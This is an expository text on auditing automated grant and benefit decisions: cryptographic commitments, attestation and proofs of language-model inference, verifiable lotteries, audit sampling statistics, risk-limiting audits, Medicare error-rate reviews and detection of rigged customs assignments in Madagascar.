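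Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that results change with the software routine, the order of the additions and the way the server groups requests. These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks and therefore everything after it.

An operator can set up a server to calculate in the same order every time, which may slow it by only a few per cent. Verde, a method from 2025, depends on this exact repetition. Several parties run the same job and resolve disagreements by recomputing, which works if at least one of them is honest. Other methods from 2025 allow for small differences between runs and check for larger ones. TOPLOC stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which an auditor can compare approximately with the values from a re-run. DiFR re-runs the model with the same seed.

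Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that fingerprints and same-seed re-runs require the model's weights (its fitted numbers), the complete input and the seed. Customers of closed commercial models never have all three, but a public agency that runs an open model can give them to its auditor. This is a strong argument for using open models in grant decisions.

An auditor can also run the same case many times. If the authorised model approves an application in only one run out of a hundred, a single logged approval is weak evidence that someone changed the model or its instructions. But if the agency received 1,200 such applications, the authorised model would approve about 12, so 1,200 logged approvals would be strong evidence of a change.

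### Fixing the rule in advance

The auditor and the agency may disagree about which version was authorised, and an agency under suspicion has a reason to point to a convenient one. The agency can prevent this dispute by publishing a cryptographic hash of the program, the settings and any model weights before the first application arrives, which commits it to that version. Joshua Kroll and six colleagues proposed such commitments for automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). The rule can stay secret until an audit, when the auditor hashes what the agency hands over and compares the result with the published hash.

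Because commitments are easy to make, an agency could commit to fifty versions of a rule and later choose the one that suits an ally. Each commitment therefore has to state which applications it covers, and every change to the rule needs a new commitment. The auditor still has to establish that the agency used the committed rule, either by re-running cases or by obtaining evidence from the computer that ran it.

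### Attestation in a grant agency

Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that even the computer's administrator can't read or change. When the program starts, the processor hashes the code and configuration and signs the result with a key traceable to the manufacturer. This is called *remote attestation*, because someone elsewhere can compare the signed hash with the approved one.

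Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed such a system for an agency that uses a language model to score research proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring guide secret so that applicants don't tailor their proposals to the model, but it also has to show that it used the guide it adopted. The process has five steps:

1. When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring guide, prompt and software in a public log.
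2. The system hashes each submitted file, reduces it to its visible text, and hashes that text too. It also reports anything that looks like a hidden instruction to the model.
3. The sealed environment starts, and the processor signs a report of what it has loaded.
4. The model scores the proposal inside the sealed environment.
5. Before the scores leave, the environment signs a bundle containing the hashes, the processor's report, the time and the scores.

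With this bundle, an auditor can check that the environment loaded the approved model and scoring guide, that the file is the one the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. If an insider had added a bonus for one municipality to the scoring guide, the guide's hash would no longer match the published one.

The steps outside the sealed environment are easier to attack. An insider might replace a file before the system hashes it, so the agency should give each applicant a receipt with the hash of the original. An insider might also score a favoured proposal twenty times and keep the best result without being detected, because every bundle would be genuine. To prevent this, the agency would have to allow only one run per proposal and log every run.

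The auditor must trust the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware, and whoever keeps the list of approved hashes. Bicakci prefers an independent custodian for the list because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest. The design is a proposal with no measured costs, and it leaves the final funding decision to a panel of people. In a fully automated agency, the payment system could reject any decision without a valid bundle.

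### Proving that a particular model gave the output

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets anyone verify, without seeing a program's secret inputs, that the program produced a certain output. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. If they are 2 and 3, anyone can verify that the program ran and produced 5, but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. A grant agency could similarly prove, without publishing an applicant's income, that its fixed rule approved her.

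Proofs for language models take much more computing power because they must cover an enormous number of calculations. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered the computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, such proofs had become feasible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that commits to a model and then proves that the model produced a particular reply. The same month, Solberg released Sable, which does this for open models.

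The table compares them with zkLLM, an older system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) used as a benchmark. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to create a proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
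| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 0.2 MB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 19 MB | 17 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s |

Progress has been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama 4 model. But the new speeds depend on powerful graphics processors. On an ordinary processor with 32 threads, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured almost nine minutes for 16 tokens with GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019.

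Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 US cents. If every application at the invented agency were that long, proving all 800,000 decisions would cost about $51,000 a year and keep two or three graphics processors busy. The proofs would take up 113 terabytes, and one processor core would need almost six months to check them. An agency that pays out 600 million euros can afford this.

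A greater difficulty is that FlashProve and Sable prove versions of the models that calculate with whole numbers, which avoids the floating-point problem but changes some of the answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 answered 81.8 per cent of the questions in a broad knowledge test correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary floating-point replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. An agency therefore could not just add proofs to its existing system, and would have to authorise the whole-number version and use it for its decisions.

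Sable can prove every token of a reply, including random choices made with a fixed seed, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. After about 19,000 proofs an outsider could reconstruct the weights, but this doesn't matter if the model is already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret but handles only 1,024 tokens, which is too short for many applications with attached documents. By default it proves only the next token after a text, which might be enough for a grant decision if the agency had the model answer yes or no in a single token.

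Song wants to prove ordinary floating-point runs by checking random samples of the computation. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass. This may be enough for the main purpose, which is to catch a company that secretly switches to a cheaper model. But someone who diverts a grant may need to change only one token, from "refused" to "granted", and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

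*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a proof that covers only a small part of the computation. The server commits to all the model's internal values in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the network. The proof takes 12 milliseconds to check.

The program that checks the proofs can have faults too. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. That guarantee covers a slow reference checker but not the fast one meant for daily use, although the two agreed on every test proof.

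A flawless proof shows only that the rule, applied to the input, gives the output. An agency can prove that it applied its authorised rule correctly even if the income figure it used was false or the rule was unfair.

### Lotteries that anyone can check

If more households qualify than the budget can cover, an agency might draw lots instead of ranking them. Re-running the draw with the agency's own random numbers proves little, because somebody may have rigged those numbers, as Eddie Tipton did in several US state lotteries.

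A checkable lottery takes its randomness from outside, after the agency has fixed everything else:

1. The agency numbers the eligible applicants, tells them their numbers, and publishes a hash of the list together with the number of grants.
2. It publishes the selection program and names a future public random value, such as the numbers from a particular national lottery draw.
3. Once the public value R is known, the program gives applicant number i the score H(R, i), where H is a hash function. The lowest scores win.
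4. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and each applicant can compare her own score with the published cutoff.

The agency doesn't know R when it finalizes the list, so it can't arrange the numbers to favour anyone. It could still put invented applicants on the list, and a fraudster with fifty false identities would have fifty chances, so someone has to check the list. The rules must also forbid a second draw, because an agency that can cancel a result for technical reasons can keep drawing until an ally wins.

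If someone might manipulate the public value, the agency can combine it with a secret number. The agency publishes the list and a hash of the secret before the draw, then reveals the secret afterward. Someone would then have to both know the secret and control the public value to steer the result. The agency might refuse to reveal a secret that produced an unwelcome result, so the rules should treat a refusal as a violation.

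A secret number is also useful for assigning cases to inspectors, as at the port in Madagascar. If the assignment depended only on a public value, an importer could work out who would inspect the goods and offer that person a bribe. With a secret number in the calculation, outsiders can check the assignment only after the inspection, when the agency reveals the number.

The seed for a language model's random choices can come from outside in the same way. In Sable, the seed depends on a number the requester supplies, so an insider can't try one seed after another until the model approves an ally. The agency would also have to stop the ally from trying many numbers, for example by using a public random value instead.

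### Software independence

Electronic voting researchers have long studied how to trust a count without trusting the software. Ronald Rivest and John Wack called a voting system *software-independent* if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the election outcome. Paper ballots that voters have checked can make a system software-independent, because officials can count them by hand.

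A benefit system would meet the same standard if every wrong payment or refusal caused by altered software left evidence that the software could not change. For a wrong refusal, the applicant can do the checking, as the voter does in an election. If the decision letter states the income and household members that the agency used, she can spot a false figure, and if the rule is also public, she can repeat the calculation.

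Detecting wrong payments requires other evidence, because the recipients are unlikely to complain. An auditor would need the committed rule, the bank's list of payments, and signed copies of the data directly from the registers. The auditor could then work out who was entitled to a grant and compare that with who received one, without using the agency's software or database. The invented agency could probably meet this standard for its income test.

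This standard would be much harder to meet with a learned model. Paper ballots show what voters chose, whatever the software did, but there is no comparable record of what an applicant's score should have been. If someone corrupted the model during training, before the agency committed to it, a re-run on independent equipment would reproduce the corrupt score. This is a reason to use fixed rules for eligibility and to limit models to tasks that people can check against a document, such as reading the income from a payslip.

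Rivest and Wack's definition requires only that a change be detectable. An election with paper ballots that nobody ever recounts could satisfy it, and so could a benefit system whose payments nobody checks against the outside evidence.

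## Random audits of completed decisions

Auditors with good outside evidence still have to decide which cases to check against it. Checking all 600,000 payments at the invented agency by hand would require an office like the one the software replaced, so auditors usually draw a random sample.

### How many audits it takes

Let p be the share of payments that someone has diverted and s the audit sensitivity. A single random audit reveals a diversion with probability p × s, because the auditor has to draw a diverted payment and also recognise it as wrong. The chance that n audits all reveal nothing is (1 − ps) multiplied by itself n times, so:

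P(at least one diversion found) = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

To find the sample size for a 95 per cent chance of detection, the auditor solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

The table applies this to the invented agency, where p is 0.002.

| Audit sensitivity | Chance of finding a diversion in 1,000 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 1,497 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 7,488 |
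| 0.02 | 4% | 74,892 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

As a rule of thumb, n is about 3/(ps), so the size of the agency hardly matters. An agency that paid six million grants, with the same share diverted, would also need about 1,500 perfect audits.

The formula also limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean sample. If 1,000 audits find nothing, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that ps is below 0.3 per cent. Up to 1,800 of the 600,000 grants could still be diverted if the audits are perfect (s = 1), and up to about 9,000 if s is 0.2. Sweden's Transport Agency stopped sampling automated permits because it never found an error, but it would have needed an estimate of s to judge how high the error rate could still have been.

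A sensitivity of s = 0.2 might mean either that auditors have a one in five chance of recognising any diversion, or that they always recognise one type of scheme, which accounts for a fifth of diversions, and never recognise the rest. In the second case, auditors will not catch an insider who uses an unrecognisable scheme, however many cases they draw.

### One discovered case

Suppose the agency audits 1,497 payments and finds one diversion. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 400 diverted grants, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 2,200, even if the audits are perfect. To estimate a diversion rate of 0.2 per cent to within 0.05 percentage points, the agency would need about 30,000 audits, 20 times as many as it needs to find one case.

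The auditor also has to distinguish diversions from ordinary errors. If the agency had the 10 per cent error rate that the Swedish Social Insurance Agency found, the 1,497 audits would turn up about 150 faulty payments, of which about three would be diversions. An auditor who treated all 150 as ordinary errors would correct the diversions without noticing the scheme.

The auditor can make better use of the discovered case by tracing how it happened. If a changed setting let the payment through, the auditor can list every other case that setting affected. In *Criminal Prosecution as a Deterrent to Health Care Fraud*, Sparrow (2009) made a similar argument to a US Senate subcommittee about Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans. Between 2000 and 2007, Medicare paid $60 million to $92 million for services and equipment that dead doctors had supposedly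 ordered. The usual remedy was to make the software reject such claims.

Sparrow considered it dangerous simply to reject claims billed for dead people. A fraudster who bills from a stolen list of names doesn't know which people on it are dead, and he can learn from the rejections which names to remove. If 1 per cent of the names belong to dead people, the whole scheme is about 100 times as large as the part visible from those claims. Sparrow assumed the 1 per cent and said that no empirical evidence existed on the size of these schemes, so the multiplier is only an illustration. Still, finding a claim for a dead person is a good reason to examine every other claim from the same source before correcting that one.

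### Medicare's falling overpayment rate

The best-documented example of low audit sensitivity comes from Medicare. From 1996 to 2002, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) drew a random sample of paid claims each year and estimated how much Medicare had overpaid. The estimate fell from 14 per cent ($23.2 billion) in 1996 to 7.1 per cent in 1998 and 6.3 per cent ($13.3 billion) in 2002. The Clinton administration used the figures to claim that it had cut health care fraud in half.

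The samples were statistically valid, but the audits were weak. Reviewers worked from medical records that providers mailed in, accepted those records as true, and did not contact most of the patients. A provider who invented both the treatment and the record would normally pass.

Sparrow offers two explanations for the decline that don't require fraud to have fallen. Automation may have reduced processing and documentation errors, which were most of what the audits could find. Fraudsters may also have learned that sending a false record that matched the claim would end the inquiry. In the early years, many providers did not reply to requests for records, and their claims counted as overpayments. As more of them replied, the measured rate would have fallen even if the records they sent were false.

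The figures can't show how much of the decline these explanations account for, and some of it may have been a real improvement. In 2000, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the method was not intended to detect kickbacks or claims for services nobody had provided. The true amount of improper payments was therefore greater than the estimate, but "how much greater, no one knows," GAO added. The inspector general kept the method anyway, arguing that changing it would make estimates from different years impossible to compare.

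### A second look at 363 claims

In 2003 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) took over measuring the error rate and enlarged the sample. By 2006 the sample covered about 160,000 claims, and the overall error rate had fallen to 4.4 per cent, according to HME News' *Medicare continues to reduce improper payments*. The larger sample made the estimate more precise but could not improve the reviewers' ability to recognise false claims.

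The HHS Office of Inspector General then tested how much the reviewers were missing by having a second contractor re-examine 363 claims for medical equipment, such as powered wheelchairs, that CMS's contractor had already reviewed (*Medical Review of Claims for the Fiscal Year 2006 Comprehensive Error Rate*, 2008). The second contractor first used the same records and procedures, then obtained further records from physicians and other providers, and in some cases interviewed patients and providers.

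| Review | Errors found in the 363 claims | Estimated error rate for medical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| CMS's contractor | 23 | 7.5% |
| Second contractor, same records | 62 | 17.3% |
| Second contractor, further records and some interviews | 93 | 28.9% |

CMS's contractor had caught only 20 of the 93 errors in the final count, a sensitivity of about 0.2. It had also reported three others that turned out not to be errors.

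Much of the gap came from how reviewers read the documents they already had. CMS's contractor conceded that it had missed 18 of the 39 extra errors found in the first re-review because it had not read the files properly. It defended its decisions on the other 21 because CMS had told it orally that it could infer a patient's need for the equipment from limited records. CMS had also told it not to count a missing proof of delivery as an error if nothing else was wrong with the claim. The equivalent for a grant agency would be ignoring whether the money had reached the applicant.

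Many of the 93 errors were probably gaps in the paperwork, and the review did not establish how many were fraud. It may have missed claims that a physician had supported with a false record. The sensitivity of 0.2 therefore applies to errors in general and was probably lower for well-prepared fraud.

An agency can estimate its audit sensitivity by having a second team re-examine some of the audited cases with better evidence. It can also slip test cases with known faults into the auditors' pile and count how many they recognise, but this measures sensitivity only to the schemes that the test writer thought of.

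Better evidence costs more per case, but the auditor needs fewer cases. Suppose a desk audit costs 50 euros and has a sensitivity of 0.2, while an audit with a visit costs 200 euros and has a sensitivity of 0.8. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the invented agency would need 7,488 desk audits or 1,871 audits with visits, and either would cost about 374,000 euros. The visits are then the better choice because they can reveal schemes that no desk audit would.

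### How Medicare measures errors today

CMS's current programme, Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT), draws a random sample of about 37,500 claims in each reporting period, according to CMS. Reviewers ask the provider for the medical records and check whether the claim met Medicare's rules on coverage, coding and billing. A claim also counts as improper if the provider sends no records, according to CMS's *What's the Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) Program?* (2022).

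Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026) reports the latest estimate, which is that 7.32 per cent of traditional Medicare payments, or $33.96 billion, were improper in fiscal year 2026. The estimate covers claims from July 2024 to June 2025. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the previous year's rate as 6.55 per cent, or $28.83 billion.

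CMS states that these figures do not measure fraud. They include payments that may have been correct but lacked sufficient documentation, and they leave out false claims backed by convincing documents. An increase could therefore mean more fraud, poorer documentation or stricter reviewers.

CMS's main process for ranking weaknesses in Medicare does not fill the gap either, according to a GAO audit from November 2026. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Recommends Changes to CMS Medicare Fraud Risk Process* (2026) reports that the process scores how likely a weakness is to cause improper payments but does not score the likelihood of fraud separately. CMS could not tell the auditors how many of the weaknesses it had identified were related to fraud. HHS agreed with three of GAO's four recommendations but rejected the fourth, which was to add comprehensive fraud risk assessments to this process.

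Low error rates can still be falsely reassuring. Medrano and Blase (2026) object that some states cite a low error rate in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, as evidence that they have little fraud (*Why CMS’s Improper Payment Rate Can’t Be Trusted*, a brief for the think tank Paragon). Oklahoma reported a Medicaid error rate of 0.15 per cent for 2025, against a national average of 6.12 per cent. Reviewers had found one error in 413 sampled items, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma reports one of the nation’s lowest Medicaid payment error rates* (2026). Around the same time, the state was dealing with an international crime ring that investigators believe had fraudulently enrolled thousands of people.

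The ring may have become active after the period under review, so the two facts don't necessarily conflict. The sample was also small. If it had been a simple random sample and the reviewers had made no mistakes, one error in 413 would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.3 per cent.

### Sampling euros instead of payments

All grants at the invented agency are the same size. But in procurement, one invoice may be worth more than a thousand others combined, and a simple random sample will probably miss it.

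Suppose an agency pays 600,000 invoices totalling 600 million euros, and one of them is a false invoice for 1.2 million. A simple random sample of 1,497 invoices has a 0.25 per cent chance of including it. If the auditor instead draws 1,497 of the euros at random and audits the invoices they belong to, the false invoice has a 95 per cent chance of selection, because it contains 0.2 per cent of the euros. The detection formula still applies, with p as the diverted share of the money.

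Financial auditors have long sampled payments with probability proportional to their amount. This method is poor at detecting many small thefts. If someone diverted 1,200 payments of 10 euros each, the same 1,497 draws would have only a 3 per cent chance of selecting any of them. The method also never selects a refused application, because no money is paid on it.

### Separate samples for groups and refusals

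In a *stratified* sample, the auditor divides the cases into groups, or strata, and draws from each one separately. Suppose administrators overrode the software in 3,000 of the 600,000 grants. A simple random sample of 1,500 would include seven or eight of those, too few to reveal much. The auditor can instead make the overrides their own stratum and examine 300 of them. To estimate the agency's overall error rate, the auditor then has to give each override less weight, because overrides are over-represented in the sample.

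Stratification also helps to locate a problem. Suppose the agency serves 100 municipalities with 6,000 grants each, and all 1,200 diversions are in one of them. In that municipality one grant in five is diverted, so with a sensitivity of 0.2, 74 audits there would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one diversion. An auditor who doesn't know where to look would need 74 audits in every municipality, or 7,400 altogether, almost as many as a simple random sample would need. But the auditor could expect about three discoveries, all in the same municipality, which would be a strong hint about the cause.

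The inspector general's early Medicare samples, with about 6,000 claims each, were too small to give separate error rates for contractors or types of service. CMS stratifies its samples partly to produce these separate rates.

Refusals need their own sample. CERT reviews refused claims as well as paid ones, according to its manual, published by HHS. The invented agency refuses 200,000 applications a year. If an insider altered the records of 1,200 entitled households so that the software refused them, those households would make up 0.6 per cent of refusals, and 498 perfect audits would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Refused applicants are likely to cooperate with an auditor because the audit may get them their grant.

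Some wrong refusals look correct when the auditor examines them individually. If diverted grants use up the budget, an entitled household may fall below the cutoff even though the software calculated its score correctly. The fault is in the cases above the cutoff, so the auditor has to examine those cases too.

### Audits that continue until the evidence is strong enough

Auditors who use a fixed sample have to guess in advance how many cases they will need. They can't check the results as they come in and stop when they like them, because a bad system will sometimes look good for a while by chance. Election auditors have developed a rigorous method for checking results along the way and deciding when to stop.

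A *risk-limiting audit* starts from the assumption that the announced winner did not really win, and continues until the paper ballots provide strong evidence against that assumption. The *risk limit* is the highest acceptable chance of confirming a wrong result. In an election with two candidates and a risk limit of 5 per cent, the audit could work as follows:

1. Officials announce the result, say 60 per cent to 40, and secure the paper ballots.
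2. The auditor starts with a score of 1.
3. The auditor draws a ballot at random. A vote for the announced winner multiplies the score by 1.2, and a vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.8.
4. If the score reaches 20, the auditor confirms the result and stops. Otherwise the auditor draws another ballot.
5. If the score never reaches 20, the auditor ends up counting every ballot by hand, and that count decides the election.

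The score works like a gambler's money. If the election was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or by 0.8, so the game is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 euro, and can't go into debt, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. This holds no matter how often the gambler stops to count, so the auditor can check the score after every ballot. If the announced loser really won, the chance of the score reaching 20 is even lower.

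If the announced result is right, the score tends to grow. When 90 of the first 150 ballots are for the winner, the score is 1.2^90 × 0.8^60, or about 20.5, and the audit can stop. The number of ballots needed is about the same for 10,000 voters as for ten million. A closer election would require more ballots, because the auditor would have to use factors closer to 1.

*Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) extends such tests to elections in which voters rank the candidates. In its simulations, auditors drew ballots one at a time until they had confirmed the outcome or inspected every ballot.

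### The same test for payments

For the invented agency, the auditor could try to disprove the assumption that at least 1 per cent of grants went to the wrong people. Each correct grant multiplies the score by 1.005, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.505. If exactly 1 per cent are wrong, the score stays the same on average, because 0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1. The auditor again stops when the score reaches 20.

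| Wrong grants found along the way | Audits before the auditor can stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 601 |
| 1 | 739 |
| 2 | 877 |

The auditor can choose other factors, as long as the game stays fair. The most extreme choice is to multiply the score by 1/0.99 for each correct grant and by 0 for a wrong one. The score then reaches 20 after 299 correct grants, but a single wrong one reduces it to 0 permanently. The detection formula also gives 299, the number of perfect audits needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error when the error rate is 1 per cent. The gentler factors require about twice as many audits of a faultless agency, but allow the auditor to continue after an error.

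A grant agency would face some obstacles in using this. The diversion in the running example affects only 0.2 per cent of grants, so an agency with no other errors would usually pass a test with a 1 per cent limit. Lowering the limit to 0.2 per cent raises the minimum number of audits to about 3,000 with the same stake. An agency where 10 per cent of cases contain ordinary errors would almost never pass such a strict test unless the auditor counted only certain faults, such as an income figure that differs from the tax register's.

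The test also depends on audit sensitivity. If auditors recognise only a fifth of wrong grants, a test that rules out a 1 per cent rate of recognisable errors rules out only a 5 per cent rate of all errors. Finally, an election audit that goes badly ends in a full hand count, which settles the result. An agency can seldom decide 600,000 grants again by hand, so it should agree with its auditor in advance what will happen if the score stays low.

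### Shekhar and colleagues' financial audits

Auditors of payments usually want to know how much money was misstated, while election audits need only a yes or no answer. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted the election method to this purpose in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*. The auditor chooses a precision ε and an error probability δ, and the audit must produce a range no wider than ε that contains the true misstated share of the money with probability at least 1 − δ.

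To do this, the auditor plays a separate game against every possible value m of the misstated share, such as 0, 1 and 2 per cent. After each audited payment, the computer updates the score for each value:

W_t(m) = W_(t−1)(m) × (1 + λ_t × (Z_t − μ_t(m)))

Here Z_t is the misstated share of the payment just audited, adjusted for how likely the auditor was to select it, μ_t(m) is the misstated share that would remain to be found if m were the true value, and λ_t is the stake. The factors 1.005 and 0.505 above come from the same formula, with λ_t = −0.5 and m = 0.01. The auditor rules out any m whose score reaches 1/δ. The remaining values form the range, and the audit ends once the range is narrow enough.

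The auditor can also narrow the range with arithmetic. If the audited payments make up 70 per cent of the money and are all correct, the misstated share can't exceed 30 per cent.

Shekhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated transactions, with ε and δ both at 5 per cent. Sampling transactions in proportion to the money involved required considerably fewer audits than giving each one the same chance of selection. Without the arithmetic limits, equal-chance sampling required auditing every transaction.

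The method can also use an AI system's estimate of how wrong each payment is. If the estimates are known to be accurate, the auditor can make each payment's chance of selection proportional to its amount multiplied by its estimate. Otherwise the auditor keeps sampling by amount and uses the estimates only to reduce random variation in the result, giving them little weight if they turn out to be uninformative. The second approach is much safer if an insider might have tampered with the AI system. An insider could lower the estimate for a diverted payment, which would make it less likely to be audited under the first approach but not the second.

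The estimates in these experiments are far too imprecise for the running example. A range 5 percentage points wide corresponds to 30 million euros at the invented agency, 25 times the diverted amount. The simulations also included many partly misstated payments, whereas diversion usually involves a few payments that are entirely wrong. The method seems better suited to estimating total losses from error and fraud than to finding a small, well-hidden scheme.

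### Random and targeted selection

Auditors can also choose cases that look suspicious, such as those with high anomaly scores, and this usually finds more problems per audit. GAO's *Medicare* (2026) reports that data analysis helped officials identify 15 providers who had allegedly billed more than $4 billion for urinary catheters they never supplied. A random sample might have included some of those claims, but a reviewer looking at one claim at a time would not have seen the sudden rise in billing.

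Suppose the invented agency can afford 2,000 perfect audits and has a list of 10,000 suspicious grants, 300 of which are diverted. The table compares three ways to use the budget.

| Use of 2,000 audits | Expected diversions found | Chance of selecting any of the 900 diversions not on the list | Estimate of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 4 | 95% | Yes, but imprecise |
| All from the suspicious list | 60 | None | No |
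| 1,500 random and 500 from the list | 18 | 89% | Yes, from the random part |

By auditing only the list, the agency would find 15 times as many diversions as it would by auditing at random, but it would have no chance of discovering the 900 that aren't on the list. It also couldn't use the results to estimate the total, because 3 per cent of the grants on the list are diverted, and applying that rate to all 600,000 would give 18,000 diversions instead of 1,200. Under the mixed plan, the agency would give up most of the extra discoveries but have a good chance of noticing a scheme that nobody suspected.

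Private health insurers rarely measure their losses with random audits, according to Sparrow. They argue that it is unfair to check honest doctors rigorously at random, and that audits of known high-risk areas bring a better return. Sparrow replies that auditors who look only where they found fraud before will keep finding it there, while new schemes grow elsewhere. Fraudsters can also avoid these targeted audits by making their claims resemble ordinary ones.

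High returns can also mislead because they may mean that an agency spends too little on controls. In his Senate testimony, Sparrow cited official returns of about $17 for every dollar spent on controlling health care fraud. He took this as a sign of underinvestment, since an agency should keep adding controls until the last dollar spent saves only about one dollar. Spending on such controls was around 0.1 per cent of payouts. At the invented agency, the same share of payouts would be 600,000 euros, enough for 7,488 audits at 80 euros each.

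Random audits may also deter people, because nobody can be sure of avoiding them. But the chance of being audited rises with the size of the scheme. With 1,497 audits a year, an applicant who obtains one false grant has a 0.25 per cent chance of being audited, while an editor who diverts 1,200 grants has a 95 per cent chance of having at least one of them audited.

Election auditors combine random and targeted selection. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) argues that auditors need to add suspicious-looking units to the random sample. The usual sample sizes assume that someone would investigate a wildly implausible count anyway, so an audit without these additions overstates its reliability. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a way to include deliberately chosen batches of ballots without invalidating the statistics.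 A simpler option for a grant agency is to report its random and targeted results separately.

### Drawing the sample outside the system

The detection formula assumes that a diverted payment is as likely to enter the sample as any other. If the agency's own software draws the sample, someone who has compromised that software may be able to exclude the diverted payments.

Timing matters for the same reason. An insider who knows in advance which applications auditors will examine can divert others, so even a random sample would contain no diversions. CERT guards against this by waiting until the contractor handling a claim has had time to process and pay it before revealing that the claim is in the sample, according to a copy of the manual from AAPC, an association of medical coders.

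The invented agency could organise its audits as follows:

1. At the end of each day, the agency sends the audit office the root hash of its decision log, so that it can't alter a record after learning that auditors have selected it.
2. The bank sends the auditor its list of payments, and the state portal sends its list of applications. The auditor draws from these lists, which also contain cases missing from the agency's log.
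3. The auditor makes the selection on a separate computer, using a public random value that nobody knew when the agency made the decisions.
4. The auditor compares the selected records with the root hash and obtains the income figures directly from the tax register.

The lists that audits sample from must not leave out whole categories of decisions. The Swedish Tax Agency's random sample excluded returns that taxpayers had approved unchanged, so it could not reveal faults in them.

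The agency should also spread the audits over the year. With about four perfect audits a day, the chance of having found a diversion passes 50 per cent after 347 audits, or about 12 weeks. By then, the agency would have paid roughly 280 of the 1,200 diverted grants. If it saved all its audits for December, it would probably discover the scheme only after paying nearly all of them.

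## Statistical tests across all decisions

Some manipulation leaves every individual case looking normal. If software sends a company's import papers to a particular customs inspector, an auditor reviewing that one assignment will find nothing wrong, since some inspector had to get the papers. The assignments become suspicious only if the same inspector gets that company's papers far more often than expected by chance. Comparing all the decisions in a log takes little computing, so an agency can search the whole log for such patterns instead of drawing a sample.

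### Customs declarations in Madagascar

The best-documented case of tampering with an automated allocation comes from Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) detected it by measuring how far the assignment of import declarations to inspectors departed from the random assignment the official rules required.

Licensed brokers file the declarations for importers, and an inspector checks each declaration and decides how much tax is due. In a typical half-year, about 16 inspectors dealt with 46 brokers, and many of them knew each other socially. Each inspector oversaw 1.3 per cent of all taxes collected in Madagascar, so a broker had much to gain from choosing a friendly inspector.

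Under the rules, brokers could not choose their inspector. The customs software had to assign each new declaration to the inspector on duty with the fewest waiting. A fast inspector would receive more declarations than a slow one, but about the same share of every broker's declarations. For example, an inspector who handled 6 per cent of all declarations at the port should have handled about 6 per cent of each broker's.

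Chalendard and colleagues compared these shares for every pair of inspector and broker, in each half-year from January 2015 to November 2017. They simulated random assignment thousands of times to find out how much the shares would vary by chance. They flagged a pair if it had more declarations than in 99 per cent of the simulations. The flagged pairs accounted for 4,661 of 45,058 declarations, or 10.3 per cent.

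### A worked example

Suppose a broker files 200 declarations and each of 16 inspectors is equally likely to get any one of them. Each inspector can expect 200/16 = 12.5 declarations. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number typically varies by chance, is √(200 × 1/16 × 15/16), or about 3.4. If one inspector gets 40, the distance from the expected number in standard deviations is

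z = (40 − 12.5) / 3.4 ≈ 8

Under random assignment, a particular inspector would get 40 or more of this broker's declarations about once in 16 billion half-years.

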